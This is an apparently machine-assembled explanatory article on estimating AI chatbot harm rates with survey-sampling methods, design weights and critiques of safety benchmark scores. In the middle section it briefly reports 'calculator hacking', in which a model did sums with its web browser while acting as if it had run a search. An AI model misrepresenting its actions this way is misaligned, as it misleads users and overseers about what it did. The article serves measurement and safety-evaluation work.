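# Weighting Safety Evaluation Sets to Estimate Harm Rates in Real AI Use

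## How a sample of conversations can estimate a harm rate

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's use in which its behaviour meets a stated definition of harm, such as the number of conversations per 100,000 in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a user in crisis. Developers and researchers usually look for such behaviour with safety evaluation sets, which are collections of test prompts that somebody wrote or selected. The failure rate on such a set describes only that set, and using it to learn about actual use requires statistical estimation. Survey statisticians have worked for more than a century on how to learn about all of a country's households or farms from a small part of them, and most of their tools also apply to conversations.

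### Traffic, evaluation sets and graders

A deployed chatbot's traffic is all of its conversations with users. Each conversation consists of turns, and a turn is a user's message followed by the model's reply. Most traffic is mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of them. The exchanges that worry safety researchers are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. Whether an exchange containing such a message is harmful depends on the model's reply.

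Such messages are rare enough that a small random sample may contain few or none, which is one reason developers build evaluation sets. A typical item is a prompt, or a conversation cut off after a user's message, and the tester has the model write the next reply. One of OpenAI's sets contains more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. By the company's automated scoring, a new version of GPT-5 was 92% compliant with the desired behaviour on that set, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen the items because they were likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The remaining 8% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model fails its users, or even users in distress. OpenAI was still testing on difficult items in September 2026, when it reported results for GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests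 from real use and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

A grader then decides which replies count as harmful. The grader may be a person, such as one of the clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI, or another language model with written instructions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used model graders throughout. Each one read a conversation and labelled only the final reply, for one kind of misbehaviour at a time.

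There are too many conversations to grade them all. ChatGPT's users were sending 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, according to a news report from Harvard (2025). At ten seconds a message, grading one day's worth would occupy about 900,000 people for an eight-hour shift. By the following summer the service had grown to more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Model graders are faster, but careful ones are expensive. Williams and colleagues ran theirs on GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, and doing that for all traffic would add at least one costly model run for every reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases, which is a large study by research standards but a tiny fraction of all traffic. Privacy also limits who can read the conversations. According to a Harvard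 account of the ChatGPT usage study, nobody on the research team ever saw what users had written.

### Why chance should pick the sample

When only part of the traffic can be labeled, it matters a great deal which part is chosen, and statisticians took decades to agree on how to choose it. According to Brewer's history of the field, A. N. Kiaer, whose writings on sampling date from 1897, struggled to convince his contemporaries that sampling was legitimate at all. In 1925 the International Statistical Institute approved two methods: random selection, in which the sample is drawn by chance, and purposive selection, in which the investigator picks groups that together seem to resemble the whole.

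The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman challenged purposive selection in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), which examined a recent Italian attempt at it. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had wanted to keep about 15% of the records of Italy's 1921 census before the rest were destroyed. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics would agree with the national averages. Those seven averages did agree, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The distributions of values agreed even less well, even for characteristics used to choose the districts.

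Neyman traced the trouble to an assumed relationship between the known characteristic used to match the sample and the unknown one being estimated. Matching on the birth rate, for example, guarantees a good estimate of income only if the two are related in the way the method requires, which for Gini and Galvani was a straight line. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate for the Italian districts and got a line that was far from straight. In general, nobody can check the assumption without the large enquiry that sampling was supposed to replace. Purposive samples may still give excellent results, but Neyman attributed those to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". With random selection, the investigator can calculate how large the error is likely to be whatever the population looks like, and Neyman reserved the word "representative" for methods with that property.

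The same objection applies to a set of prompts assembled to look like real use. The set may have the right mix of topics and languages and still give a badly wrong harm rate, because only the assembler's judgement connects that mix to the rate of harm.

Neyman recommended stratified random sampling for general use. The investigator divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Arthur Bowley, the English statistician who had done most to establish sampling in practice, had considered only samples in which each stratum's share equals its share of the population. Neyman dropped that restriction, which allows an investigator to sample heavily from a small, dangerous part of the traffic and still draw correct conclusions about the whole.

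### Weights, bias and standard error

In a probability sample every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and that chance is never zero. For conversation $i$ the chance is its inclusion probability:

$$\pi_i = \Pr(i \text{ enters the sample}), \qquad \pi_i > 0$$

The design weight is one divided by the inclusion probability, or the number of conversations that a sampled conversation stands for:

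$$w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

OpenAI, for example, used a 0.1% sample of users who joined between October 2025 and May 2026 to study how people's use of ChatGPT develops. If OpenAI chose these users purely at random, each had an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000 and a design weight of 1,000.

Now let $y_i$ be 1 if conversation $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $N$ be the number of conversations in the population. The true harm rate $R$ is the average of $y_i$ over all $N$. The estimate $\hat{R}$ uses only the sample $s$, and counts each harmful conversation as many times as its weight says:

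$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in s} w_i\, y_i$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. A harmful conversation with an inclusion probability of 1 in 500 enters one sample in 500 on average, and it counts as 500 when it does. Over many repeated samples, it therefore contributes an average of one, the correct count for a single conversation. This is also why no inclusion probability may be zero. A conversation that can never enter the sample contributes nothing, and weighting the others can make up for it only by luck.

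An estimate can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the gap between the average of the estimate over many repeated samples and the truth:

$$\text{Bias}(\hat{R}) = E(\hat{R}) - R$$

where $E$ stands for the average over repetitions. Variance measures how far single estimates scatter around their own average:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = E\big[(\hat{R} - E(\hat{R}))^2\big]$$

Labeling more conversations reduces the variance of the estimated harm rate, but it doesn't reduce bias from how the conversations were chosen or averaged. If the estimate is biased, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

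Since variance is in squared units, people usually report its square root, the standard error:

$$\text{SE}(\hat{R}) = \sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat{R})}$$

For a plain random sample of $n$ conversations from a much larger population, this comes to about $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. A confidence interval, a term that Neyman proposed in the 1934 paper, turns the standard error into a range. In large samples the usual 95% interval is

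$$\hat{R} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}(\hat{R})$$

If someone repeatedly drew samples and computed 95% intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 40 harmful conversations per 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations has a standard error of 6.3 per 100,000, and a typical interval runs from about 28 to 52. With a sample of a million, it runs from about 36 to 44. Labeling ten times as many conversations therefore makes the interval about a third as wide. The size of the population barely affects the width, so a million labels give nearly the same precision for a service with a billion conversations as for one with a hundred million.

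### A week of 100 million conversations

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations in a week, and its developer sorts them into three strata. The flagged stratum holds conversations that an automatic filter has marked as possible trouble. The sensitive stratum holds unflagged conversations on subjects such as health, relationships or self-harm. The ordinary stratum holds everything else. Suppose also that the true harm rate in each stratum is known, although nobody could know it in practice.

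| Stratum | Conversations | Share of traffic | Harm rate | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98,000,000 | 98% | 0.01% | 9,800 |
| Sensitive | 1,900,000 | 1.9% | 1% | 19,000 |
| Flagged | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10,000 |
| All | 100,000,000 | 100% | 0.0388% | 38,800 |

The true harm rate is 38.8 per 100,000. About a quarter of the harmful conversations are in the ordinary stratum because it contains 98 million conversations, even though each one is very unlikely to be harmful. Another quarter are in the flagged stratum, so a developer who counted only confirmed flags would miss almost three-quarters of the total. Nine in ten flags are false alarms, which can happen even with a good filter when harm is rare. OpenAI compares detecting rare conversations to testing for a rare disease. When one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people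 than sick ones.

The numbers in the example are made up but realistic. Messages about relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT use, according to the newsletter forklightning, which gives an insider's account of the usage study. Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 cases per 100,000 in real traffic of "calculator hacking", a behavior in which GPT-5.4 does sums with its web browser while acting as if it had run a search. This is milder than what most people mean by harm, but it is about as rare as the overall harm rate in the example.

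Now the developer draws 1,000 conversations at random from each stratum and has all 3,000 graded without error, which takes one person 50 hours at a minute each. On average, the grader will find 0.1 harmful conversations among the ordinary ones, 10 among the sensitive and 100 among the flagged, for a total of 110.1. Dividing by 3,000 gives a harm rate of 3.67%.

That is about 95 times the true rate. Applied to the whole week, it would give 3.67 million harmful conversations instead of the actual 38,800. Every label is correct and the conversations were picked at random within each stratum, so the error comes entirely from the averaging. A plain average treats the flagged stratum as a third of the traffic, when it is a thousandth. The 3.67% figure would be correct for a service where people hold flagged, sensitive and ordinary conversations equally often. The average also depends on how many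 conversations the developer grades from each stratum. If the developer grades 1,500 flagged conversations instead of 1,000, the expected average rises to 4.57%, although the true rate stays the same.

Design weights undo the distortion. Each sampled conversation counts for as many as it represents:

| Stratum | Inclusion probability | Design weight | Harmful conversations expected in sample | Weight × expected number |
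|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 98,000 | 98,000 | 0.1 | 9,800 |
| Sensitive | 1 in 1,900 | 1,900 | 10 | 19,000 |
| Flagged | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last column adds up to 38,800, the true total. The same sum is often easier to do with shares. Multiply the harm rate found in each stratum by that stratum's share of the traffic, and add:

$$0.98 \times 0.0001 + 0.019 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.000388$$

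or 38.8 per 100,000 again. Grading 1,500 flagged conversations would leave this result alone, because the flagged weight would drop from 100 to about 67.

The weighted estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average, but the estimate from any single week's sample can be far off. About nine samples in ten contain no harmful ordinary conversations. If the other two strata produce their expected numbers of harmful conversations, the estimate from such a sample is 29 per 100,000. Most of the remaining samples contain exactly one harmful ordinary conversation, which has a weight of 98,000 and raises the estimate to 127 per 100,000. The standard error is 31.6 per 100,000, about four-fifths of the rate the developer is trying to measure, and the textbook 95% interval around 38.8 would extend below zero.

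The unweighted average is much more precise relative to its size than the weighted estimate. Its standard error is 0.33 percentage points, less than a tenth of its value, and its interval runs from about 3.0% to 4.3%. But a reader who chose between the two results by relative precision would choose the one that is wrong by a factor of 95. About 96% of the weighted estimate's variance comes from the ordinary stratum, so dividing the same 3,000 labels differently among the strata would make that estimate more precise.

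## What exactly is being estimated: which use, which unit, which harm

The figure of 38.8 per 100,000 in the invented week is the share of that week's conversations that met the developer's definition of harm. Counting users instead of conversations, or counting only a narrower kind of harm, would give a different figure for the same week. So before collecting any data, an investigator should write down the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study will estimate. For a harm rate, the estimand specifies the product, the period, the unit to count, the definition of harm, and the way to combine the results into one figure. The product and the period define the target population, which is all the use that the estimate should describe.

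### Product, period and definition

A single product can have several populations of use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over 398,707 conversations from late 2024 to detect emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or the chatbot's use of pet names. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. These cues are not harms in themselves, but if a harm connected with emotional attachment follows the same pattern, a rate estimated from typed conversations alone will be too low for any product that people also use by voice.

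The model behind a product name can also change. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and cut the responses that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. A harm rate for September 2025 therefore applies to a different model than one for November, and a rate for the whole autumn combines the two.

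The definition of harm can change the estimated rate even when neither the product nor its users have changed. On Instagram, the share of views going to adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample.

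A definition can also leave out most of what people would call harm. Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's user-safety engineering until 2015, told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90% of the issues people reported at that time did not technically violate company policy. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), the content looked benign to outside observers in half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences. A grader who checks chatbot transcripts against a written policy misses harm in the same way. The resulting rate may count policy violations accurately but be a poor measure of how many users came away worse off.

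### Turns, conversations and users

Suppose that 20 million people had the 100 million conversations in the invented week, an average of five each. If each of the 38,800 harmful conversations involved a different person, 0.194% of users had at least one that week. If each affected person had ten of them, only 3,880 people were affected, or 0.0194% of users. The rate per conversation is 0.0388% in both cases.

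The lower user rate is not obviously better news. It describes fewer people, each of whom had ten harmful conversations in seven days.

Rates per turn have the same problem. Suppose the conversations contain 500 million turns, and each harmful conversation has exactly one harmful turn. The rate is then 7.76 per 100,000 turns. To get from there to users, write $r$ for the harm rate per turn, $t$ for the average number of turns per user, and $h$ for the average number of harmful turns among users who had at least one:

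$$\text{share of users affected} = \frac{r \times t}{h}$$

With 25 turns per user, $r \times t$ is 0.194%. Dividing by an $h$ of 1 or 10 gives the two user rates above. The developer can get $t$ from its usage counts, but $h$ depends on how harm clusters, and a random sample of turns gives almost no information about that. A sample of one turn in 10,000 will rarely include two harmful turns from the same person, even if it measures $r$ well. The formula $1-(1-r)^t$, the chance of at least one harmful turn in $t$ independent tries, avoids estimating $h$ only by assuming that harm hardly clusters. It therefore gives 0.194% again.

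The limited evidence available suggests that harm does cluster among certain users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and measured the share of each person's conversations that set off each of several classifiers for emotional cues. Most of the classifiers fired rarely for most users, often in less than 1% of their conversations. They fired regularly for the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of all conversations. Heavy voice users are an unusual group and emotional cues are a loose stand-in for harm, so the result doesn't supply a value of $h$ for any particular harm, but it does make the assumption of independence hard to defend.

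To estimate $h$, a developer can sample users and grade everything each of them did, but the rate per conversation is then less precise if harm is concentrated in a few users. A random sample of 20,000 users from the invented week would include about 100,000 conversations. If each harmful conversation involves a different user, the standard error of the conversation rate is about 6 per 100,000, about the same as for a simple random sample of conversations. If each affected user has ten harmful conversations, the sample contains about four affected users on average, and the standard error rises to about 20 per 100,000.

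Clustering also affects how the user rate changes over longer periods. If the same 0.194% of users experience harm every week, the yearly rate is also 0.194%. If harm affects a new random set of users each week, about 9.6% of users will have experienced it after 52 weeks. The rate per conversation is the same for the week and the year in both cases, but the user rate can grow with the period, so it means very little unless the period is stated.

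Conversations are a difficult unit to use because they vary in length. A common rule counts a conversation as harmful if any turn in it is, and Phang and colleagues note that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 0.2% of harmless two-turn conversations and 4.9% of harmless fifty-turn ones.

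Even after choosing users and conversations, the investigator has to decide how to average. Suppose one person has 50 conversations, ten of them harmful, and 50 other people have one harmless conversation each. Then 10% of conversations are harmful, and about 2% of users had a harmful conversation. The average of users' individual harm rates, which weights everyone equally regardless of how much they use the product, is about 0.4%.

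### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates in two units for three kinds of sensitive conversation:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users); suicidal ideation or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

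The user figures are three to seven times the message figures. In the suicide row, part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the user figure counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit ones and suicidal thoughts. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed.

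Combined with the service's total size, the psychosis row gives a rough measure of how much flagged messages cluster among users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI data shows hundreds of thousands of users display signs of mental health challenges* uses a total of about 18 billion messages a week, so 0.01% of messages is 1.8 million. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% of users is about 560,000 people. That is about 3.2 flagged messages per flagged person. If each flagged message had come from a different person, 0.225% of users would have been flagged, about three times the published share. However, the message percentage has only one significant digit, and rounding alone would allow anything from about 1.5 to 5 flagged messages per person.

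### Raising a subject and getting a bad answer

Those percentages describe only what users write. A harm rate also needs the share of such messages that the model answers badly, and then the product of the two:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \Pr(\text{subject}) \times \Pr(\text{bad answer} \mid \text{subject})$$

where the bar means "given that". The invented week's overall rate was a sum of such products, with strata in place of subjects.

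News coverage of the October estimates shows how easily the terms get mixed up. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) correctly calculated that 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million people. It then reported that ChatGPT's tools are trained to direct people to crisis helplines, and that OpenAI "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time". The 9% appears to come from OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, on which the new model complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time. It is a failure rate on a challenge set (prompts chosen because they are hard), and it covers every departure from the desired behaviour, not just leaving out a helpline.

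If the 9% failure rate held in ordinary use, the 0.05% of messages that are suicidal would produce 4.5 bad answers per 100,000 messages, or 810,000 a week. A 1% failure rate would produce 90,000 a week. OpenAI published an estimate that responses that don't fully comply fell by 65% in real use, but that could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can calculate the number of bad answers.

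Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose this multiplication as a general correction for benchmark scores. They take refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, from the benchmark AIR 2024, and multiply the share of requests it did not refuse by how common each subject is in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations:

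| Subject | Not refused on benchmark | Share of real requests | Product, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last two products are recalculated from the formula because the printed ones (1,150 and 120) do not follow from it. On the benchmark, the model was seven times as likely to comply with a sexual request as with one about self-harm. In estimated use the ratio is about 800, almost entirely because people make sexual requests far more often. The products are harm rates only if real requests on a subject are as hard to handle as the benchmark's and every request the model doesn't refuse ends in harm. Many people who mention self-harm need an answer, and refusing may harm them.

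### Views and viewers

Social media companies settled on a unit years before chatbots became popular. They count how often people see violating content, and give little weight to how many violating posts exist. Facebook (2019) compared its measure, which it calls prevalence, to the concentration of a pollutant in air. If post $j$ has $C_j$ views, and $Y_j$ is 1 when it violates the rules and 0 when it doesn't, then

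$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

Reviewers label a sample of views, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's "violative view rate" the same way, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of measure for Pinterest.

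The choice between counting posts and counting views matters because some posts get far more views than others. Suppose ten of 1,000 posts break the rules and the other 990 get 1,000 views each. If the ten get ten views each, they account for 1% of posts and 0.01% of views. If one of the ten gets a million views instead, the ten account for about half of all views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gave a similar reason for ignoring how long a post stays up: hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes.

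A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so a rate per turn is already close to a rate per view. Neither rate measures how many people were exposed. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* points out that someone who sees the same post every morning for a week accounts for seven views but one viewer.

Critics argue that reporting harm as a share of views makes it look small. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* compares this to measuring Mount Everest in light-years, and restates the hate speech on Facebook as 577,430 views a year per 100,000 Australian users. That average of nearly six views per person sounds much worse than a small fraction of a percent, but neither figure shows how many people saw hate speech. The average would be about the same whether every user saw it six times or one user in a hundred saw it 600 times.

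Surveys of users count people. Bejar reported that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous seven days, a figure that the company's researchers had revised down from 24.4%. This figure and prevalence figures of around 0.1% can both be correct, because they differ in unit, in population and in who decides what counts as harm.

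### Severity

All of these rates count a harmful conversation as one, whether the model gave careless advice about a diet or encouraged a suicide. Risk analysts usually weight each type of harm by how bad it is. If harm of type $k$ occurs at rate $p_k$ and has severity $s_k$, then

$$\text{expected harm per conversation} = \sum_k p_k\, s_k$$

Suppose that 100 of the invented week's 38,800 harmful conversations involve grave harm and the rest mild harm. A new model halves the mild cases and doubles the grave ones, with traffic unchanged. The last two columns add up the week's harm in units of one mild case:

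| Model | Mild cases | Grave cases | Harm rate per 100,000 | Total harm if a grave case counts as 100 mild ones | Total harm if it counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 38,700 | 100 | 38.8 | 48,700 | 138,700 |
| New | 19,350 | 200 | 19.6 | 39,350 | 219,350 |

The harm rate has halved, but the new model is an improvement only on a severity scale where a grave case counts for less than 193.5 mild ones.

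No measurement supplies that exchange rate, and most severity scales in use have little justification. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Multiplying by scores on a scale from 1 to 5 assumes that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2, but the scale only establishes that a 4 is worse. An unweighted harm rate has the same problem, because it treats every harm as equally severe. A developer can at least publish the rate at each severity level separately, along with the exchange rate at which its conclusion would reverse.

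Some harms have a natural unit, such as money. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations cost a medium-sized platform about $14,000 a year. They multiply a 0.6% benchmark failure rate by the share of requests that are relevant and hostile (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. Using damages near the top of the plausible range, $2.9 million, raises the estimate about 90-fold, to about $1.25 million, with no change to the other terms.

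For teenagers' mental health, one study used a four-level clinical scale, which experts converted into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. It multiplied those weights by the shortfall in the quality of each model's replies and by a rough estimate of how many such conversations the model has in a month. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol had about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5, although 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the "good" threshold. The gap comes from the assumed number of conversations, 46,200 a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. Per conversation, the order reverses, with 0.34 units of potential harm for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5. The total is useful for deciding where a fix would help the most people, while a parent choosing between the two chatbots would want the figure per conversation.

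## Why a benchmark score is not a harm rate

Most published figures on AI safety come from benchmarks, which are evaluation sets with a fixed scoring method that people use to compare models. A model that fails on 5% of a benchmark's prompts does not necessarily fail in about 5% of real use. The same models can get very different scores on different benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran 13 open-source models on five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. Four of the benchmarks score unsafe behaviour from 0 to 1, and the models' average scores on them were 0.20, 0.21, 0.57 and 0.97. At most one of those figures could be the share of real use in which the models do harm.

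### What the inference assumes

Getting from "fails on 5% of test prompts" to "fails in 5% of use" takes five premises:

1. The figure refers to a stated population of use.
2. Every kind of conversation in that population had some chance of getting into the test set.
3. The test set has the same mix of subjects as real use, or known inclusion probabilities make it possible to correct the mix.
4. Within each subject, the test prompts are as likely to cause a failure as users' own messages.
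5. The grader counts the same replies as failures that the harm rate counts as harm.

Benchmarks usually don't define the population of real AI use that their scores are meant to describe. Yu and colleagues found that scoring schemes rarely specify what real-world quantity they approximate. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is fairly specific by comparison. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, it covers English text chat with a naive or moderately knowledgeable user who has malicious or vulnerable intent. This specifies a type of user but no product or period, and nobody knows what share of a chatbot's traffic comes from such users.

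Many benchmarks also contain no harmless requests. Leaving them out inflates the failure rate, because most real conversations are harmless and go well. It also hides any harm that arises in ordinary conversations, which was a quarter of the total in the invented week. And 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only single exchanges, so they cannot detect failures that develop over a long conversation.

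A plain average weights each subject by its number of prompts in the benchmark. With equal quotas, self-harm counts as much as sexual content, although sexual requests are about 120 times as common in WildChat. Design weights could correct this if the prompts had inclusion probabilities, but a prompt written for a test has none. It wasn't sampled from a list of conversations, so it doesn't represent any particular number of them.

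Benchmark authors also tend to select prompts that make models fail, or that seem likely to. The prompts in HarmEval, one of the five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, were filtered with a toxicity classifier at a threshold of 0.7, which would probably have excluded a politely worded request for help with a fraud.

The last premise, about the grader, can fail even when all the others hold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored the models' replies to one benchmark's prompts using all five benchmarks' methods. That benchmark's own method classified 97% of the replies as unsafe, while the other four classified about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% as unsafe.

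A little algebra separates the error due to the mix of subjects from the error due to difficulty. For subject $k$, let $W_k$ be its share of real use and $q_k$ its share of the test prompts. Let $r_k$ be the harm rate in real use and $b_k$ the failure rate on the test prompts. The benchmark score is $B = \sum_k q_k b_k$, the true harm rate is $R = \sum_k W_k r_k$, and the difference between them is

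$$B - R = \sum_k (q_k - W_k)\, b_k + \sum_k W_k\,(b_k - r_k)$$

The first sum is the error from the wrong mix of prompts. The second is the error from prompts that are harder or easier than those users send.

Suppose a developer tests the chatbot from the invented week on 500 sensitive and 500 flagged prompts, all picked for difficulty, and it fails on 10% of the sensitive ones and 40% of the flagged ones. The score is 25%, about 640 times the true harm rate of 0.0388%. Weighting the two failure rates by the strata's actual shares of traffic removes most of the error:

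$$0.019 \times 0.10 + 0.001 \times 0.40 = 0.0023$$

That is 230 per 100,000, still about six times the true 38.8, because the prompts are harder than real messages. With prompts only as hard as real messages, the same calculation would have given 29 per 100,000, which is too low because the benchmark has no ordinary conversations. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the benchmark was built. A failure rate on hard prompts can be hundreds of times higher than the harm rate, so it is not safe to treat it as a lower bound and add a safety margin, as Yu and colleagues suggest for risk in deployment.

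### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of prompts that a model passes or fails. They object that authors often present this share as a probability of unsafe behaviour, and they recommend calling it an "observed frequency" instead. The new name would help, but the difference between a benchmark score and a harm rate lies in which cases are scored, not in the pass-or-fail scoring. A harm rate is also an average of ones and zeros, but it is taken over real uses of the model rather than benchmark prompts.

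The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only predefined risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Another 33 of the 210 test for new forms of risks that are already understood, and only two are designed to find unforeseen risks. Benchmarks can still be used to estimate the rate of one defined harm, but a combined score can't be read as the rate of all harm, because failures that nobody thought to test count as zero.

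### Weighting scores by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose correcting for the mix of subjects by multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common the subject is in real use. However, their main table swaps Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates for sexual content and for violence or extremism, and swaps the products too. The full results in the paper's appendix show that the model did not refuse 19.4% of sexual requests and 15.2% of those about violence or extremism. Per 100,000 requests, the correct products are therefore about 1,150 for sexual content and 120 for violence or extremism, not the 901 and 153 that follow from the main table's refusal rates. The printed products make violence look ten times as frequent as sexual content, when the correct estimate is about a tenth as large.

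The appendix covers 20 models, and it shows that the weights can change which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues write that their correction preserves model rankings. This is true within a subject, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it isn't true of the total. Claude 3 Opus and the small version of Llama 3 change places:

| Subject | Share of real requests | Opus: not refused | Llama: not refused | Opus: product per 100,000 | Llama: product per 100,000 |
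|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 2.2% | 10.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.14% | 9.0% | 17.8% | 13 | 25 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.79% | 17.2% | 20.7% | 136 | 164 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 1,850 | 1,174 |
| Plain average, or total | | 14.9% | 17.1% | 2,000 | 1,368 |

Opus refuses more often on three of the four subjects and has the better unweighted average. But sexual requests are so common that they make up more than 90% of its weighted total. The four subjects together account for about 7% of requests, and the calculation counts the other 93% as harmless.

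It also assumes that the benchmark's prompts are about as hard as users' own requests, and the comparison between Opus and Llama depends heavily on this. On the benchmark's sexual requests, Opus's compliance rate is 11.4 percentage points higher than Llama's. Opus would be ahead again if that gap were 0.7 points or less on users' own sexual requests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found that benchmark prompts are far more similar to each other (a similarity score of 0.18) than to 9,089 real user queries (0.057). This shows that the prompts cover little of ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attempts at misuse, since most real queries are harmless.

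A benchmark score can also differ from the harm rate because people make different kinds of requests within a single subject. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and role-playing a story. Suppose a model complies with 2% of the planning requests and 40% of the role-play requests. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give a compliance rate of 21%. The rate in actual use would be 38% if 95% of users' requests under that label were role-play, and 4% if only 5% were. The label's share of all requests is the same in both cases, so multiplying the benchmark score by that share can't correct the error.

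Safety scores also depend on which benchmark's prompts are used. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the scoring method fixed and changed only the prompt set, the estimated share of unsafe replies typically varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from different mixes of subjects. Still, with differences this large, there is no particular reason to think that any published prompt set matches what users ask.

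One could check whether the benchmark's failure rate on a subject matches the rate in real use by running the model on a random sample of users' real requests about that subject. But that sample would give a better estimate than the corrected benchmark. Yu and colleagues say that they are not aiming for precise risk estimates, and their method works for coarse comparisons between subjects. A tenfold error in either failure rate would still leave a large gap between sexual content and self-harm, which differ by a factor of a thousand, but it could easily hide a difference of a third between two models.

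### Real conversations, selected to be hard

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are closer to actual use than most test sets. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced them because OpenAI's models had nearly stopped failing on its standard set of forbidden requests. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, had a perfect score in six of the standard set's eight categories. The Production Benchmarks consist of conversations in several languages, most with many turns, and a model grades the replies for violations of OpenAI's policies. ChatGPT agent's share of acceptable replies ranged from 80.3% for threatening harassment to 98.9% for extremism, and was higher than the older model o3's in all 11 categories.

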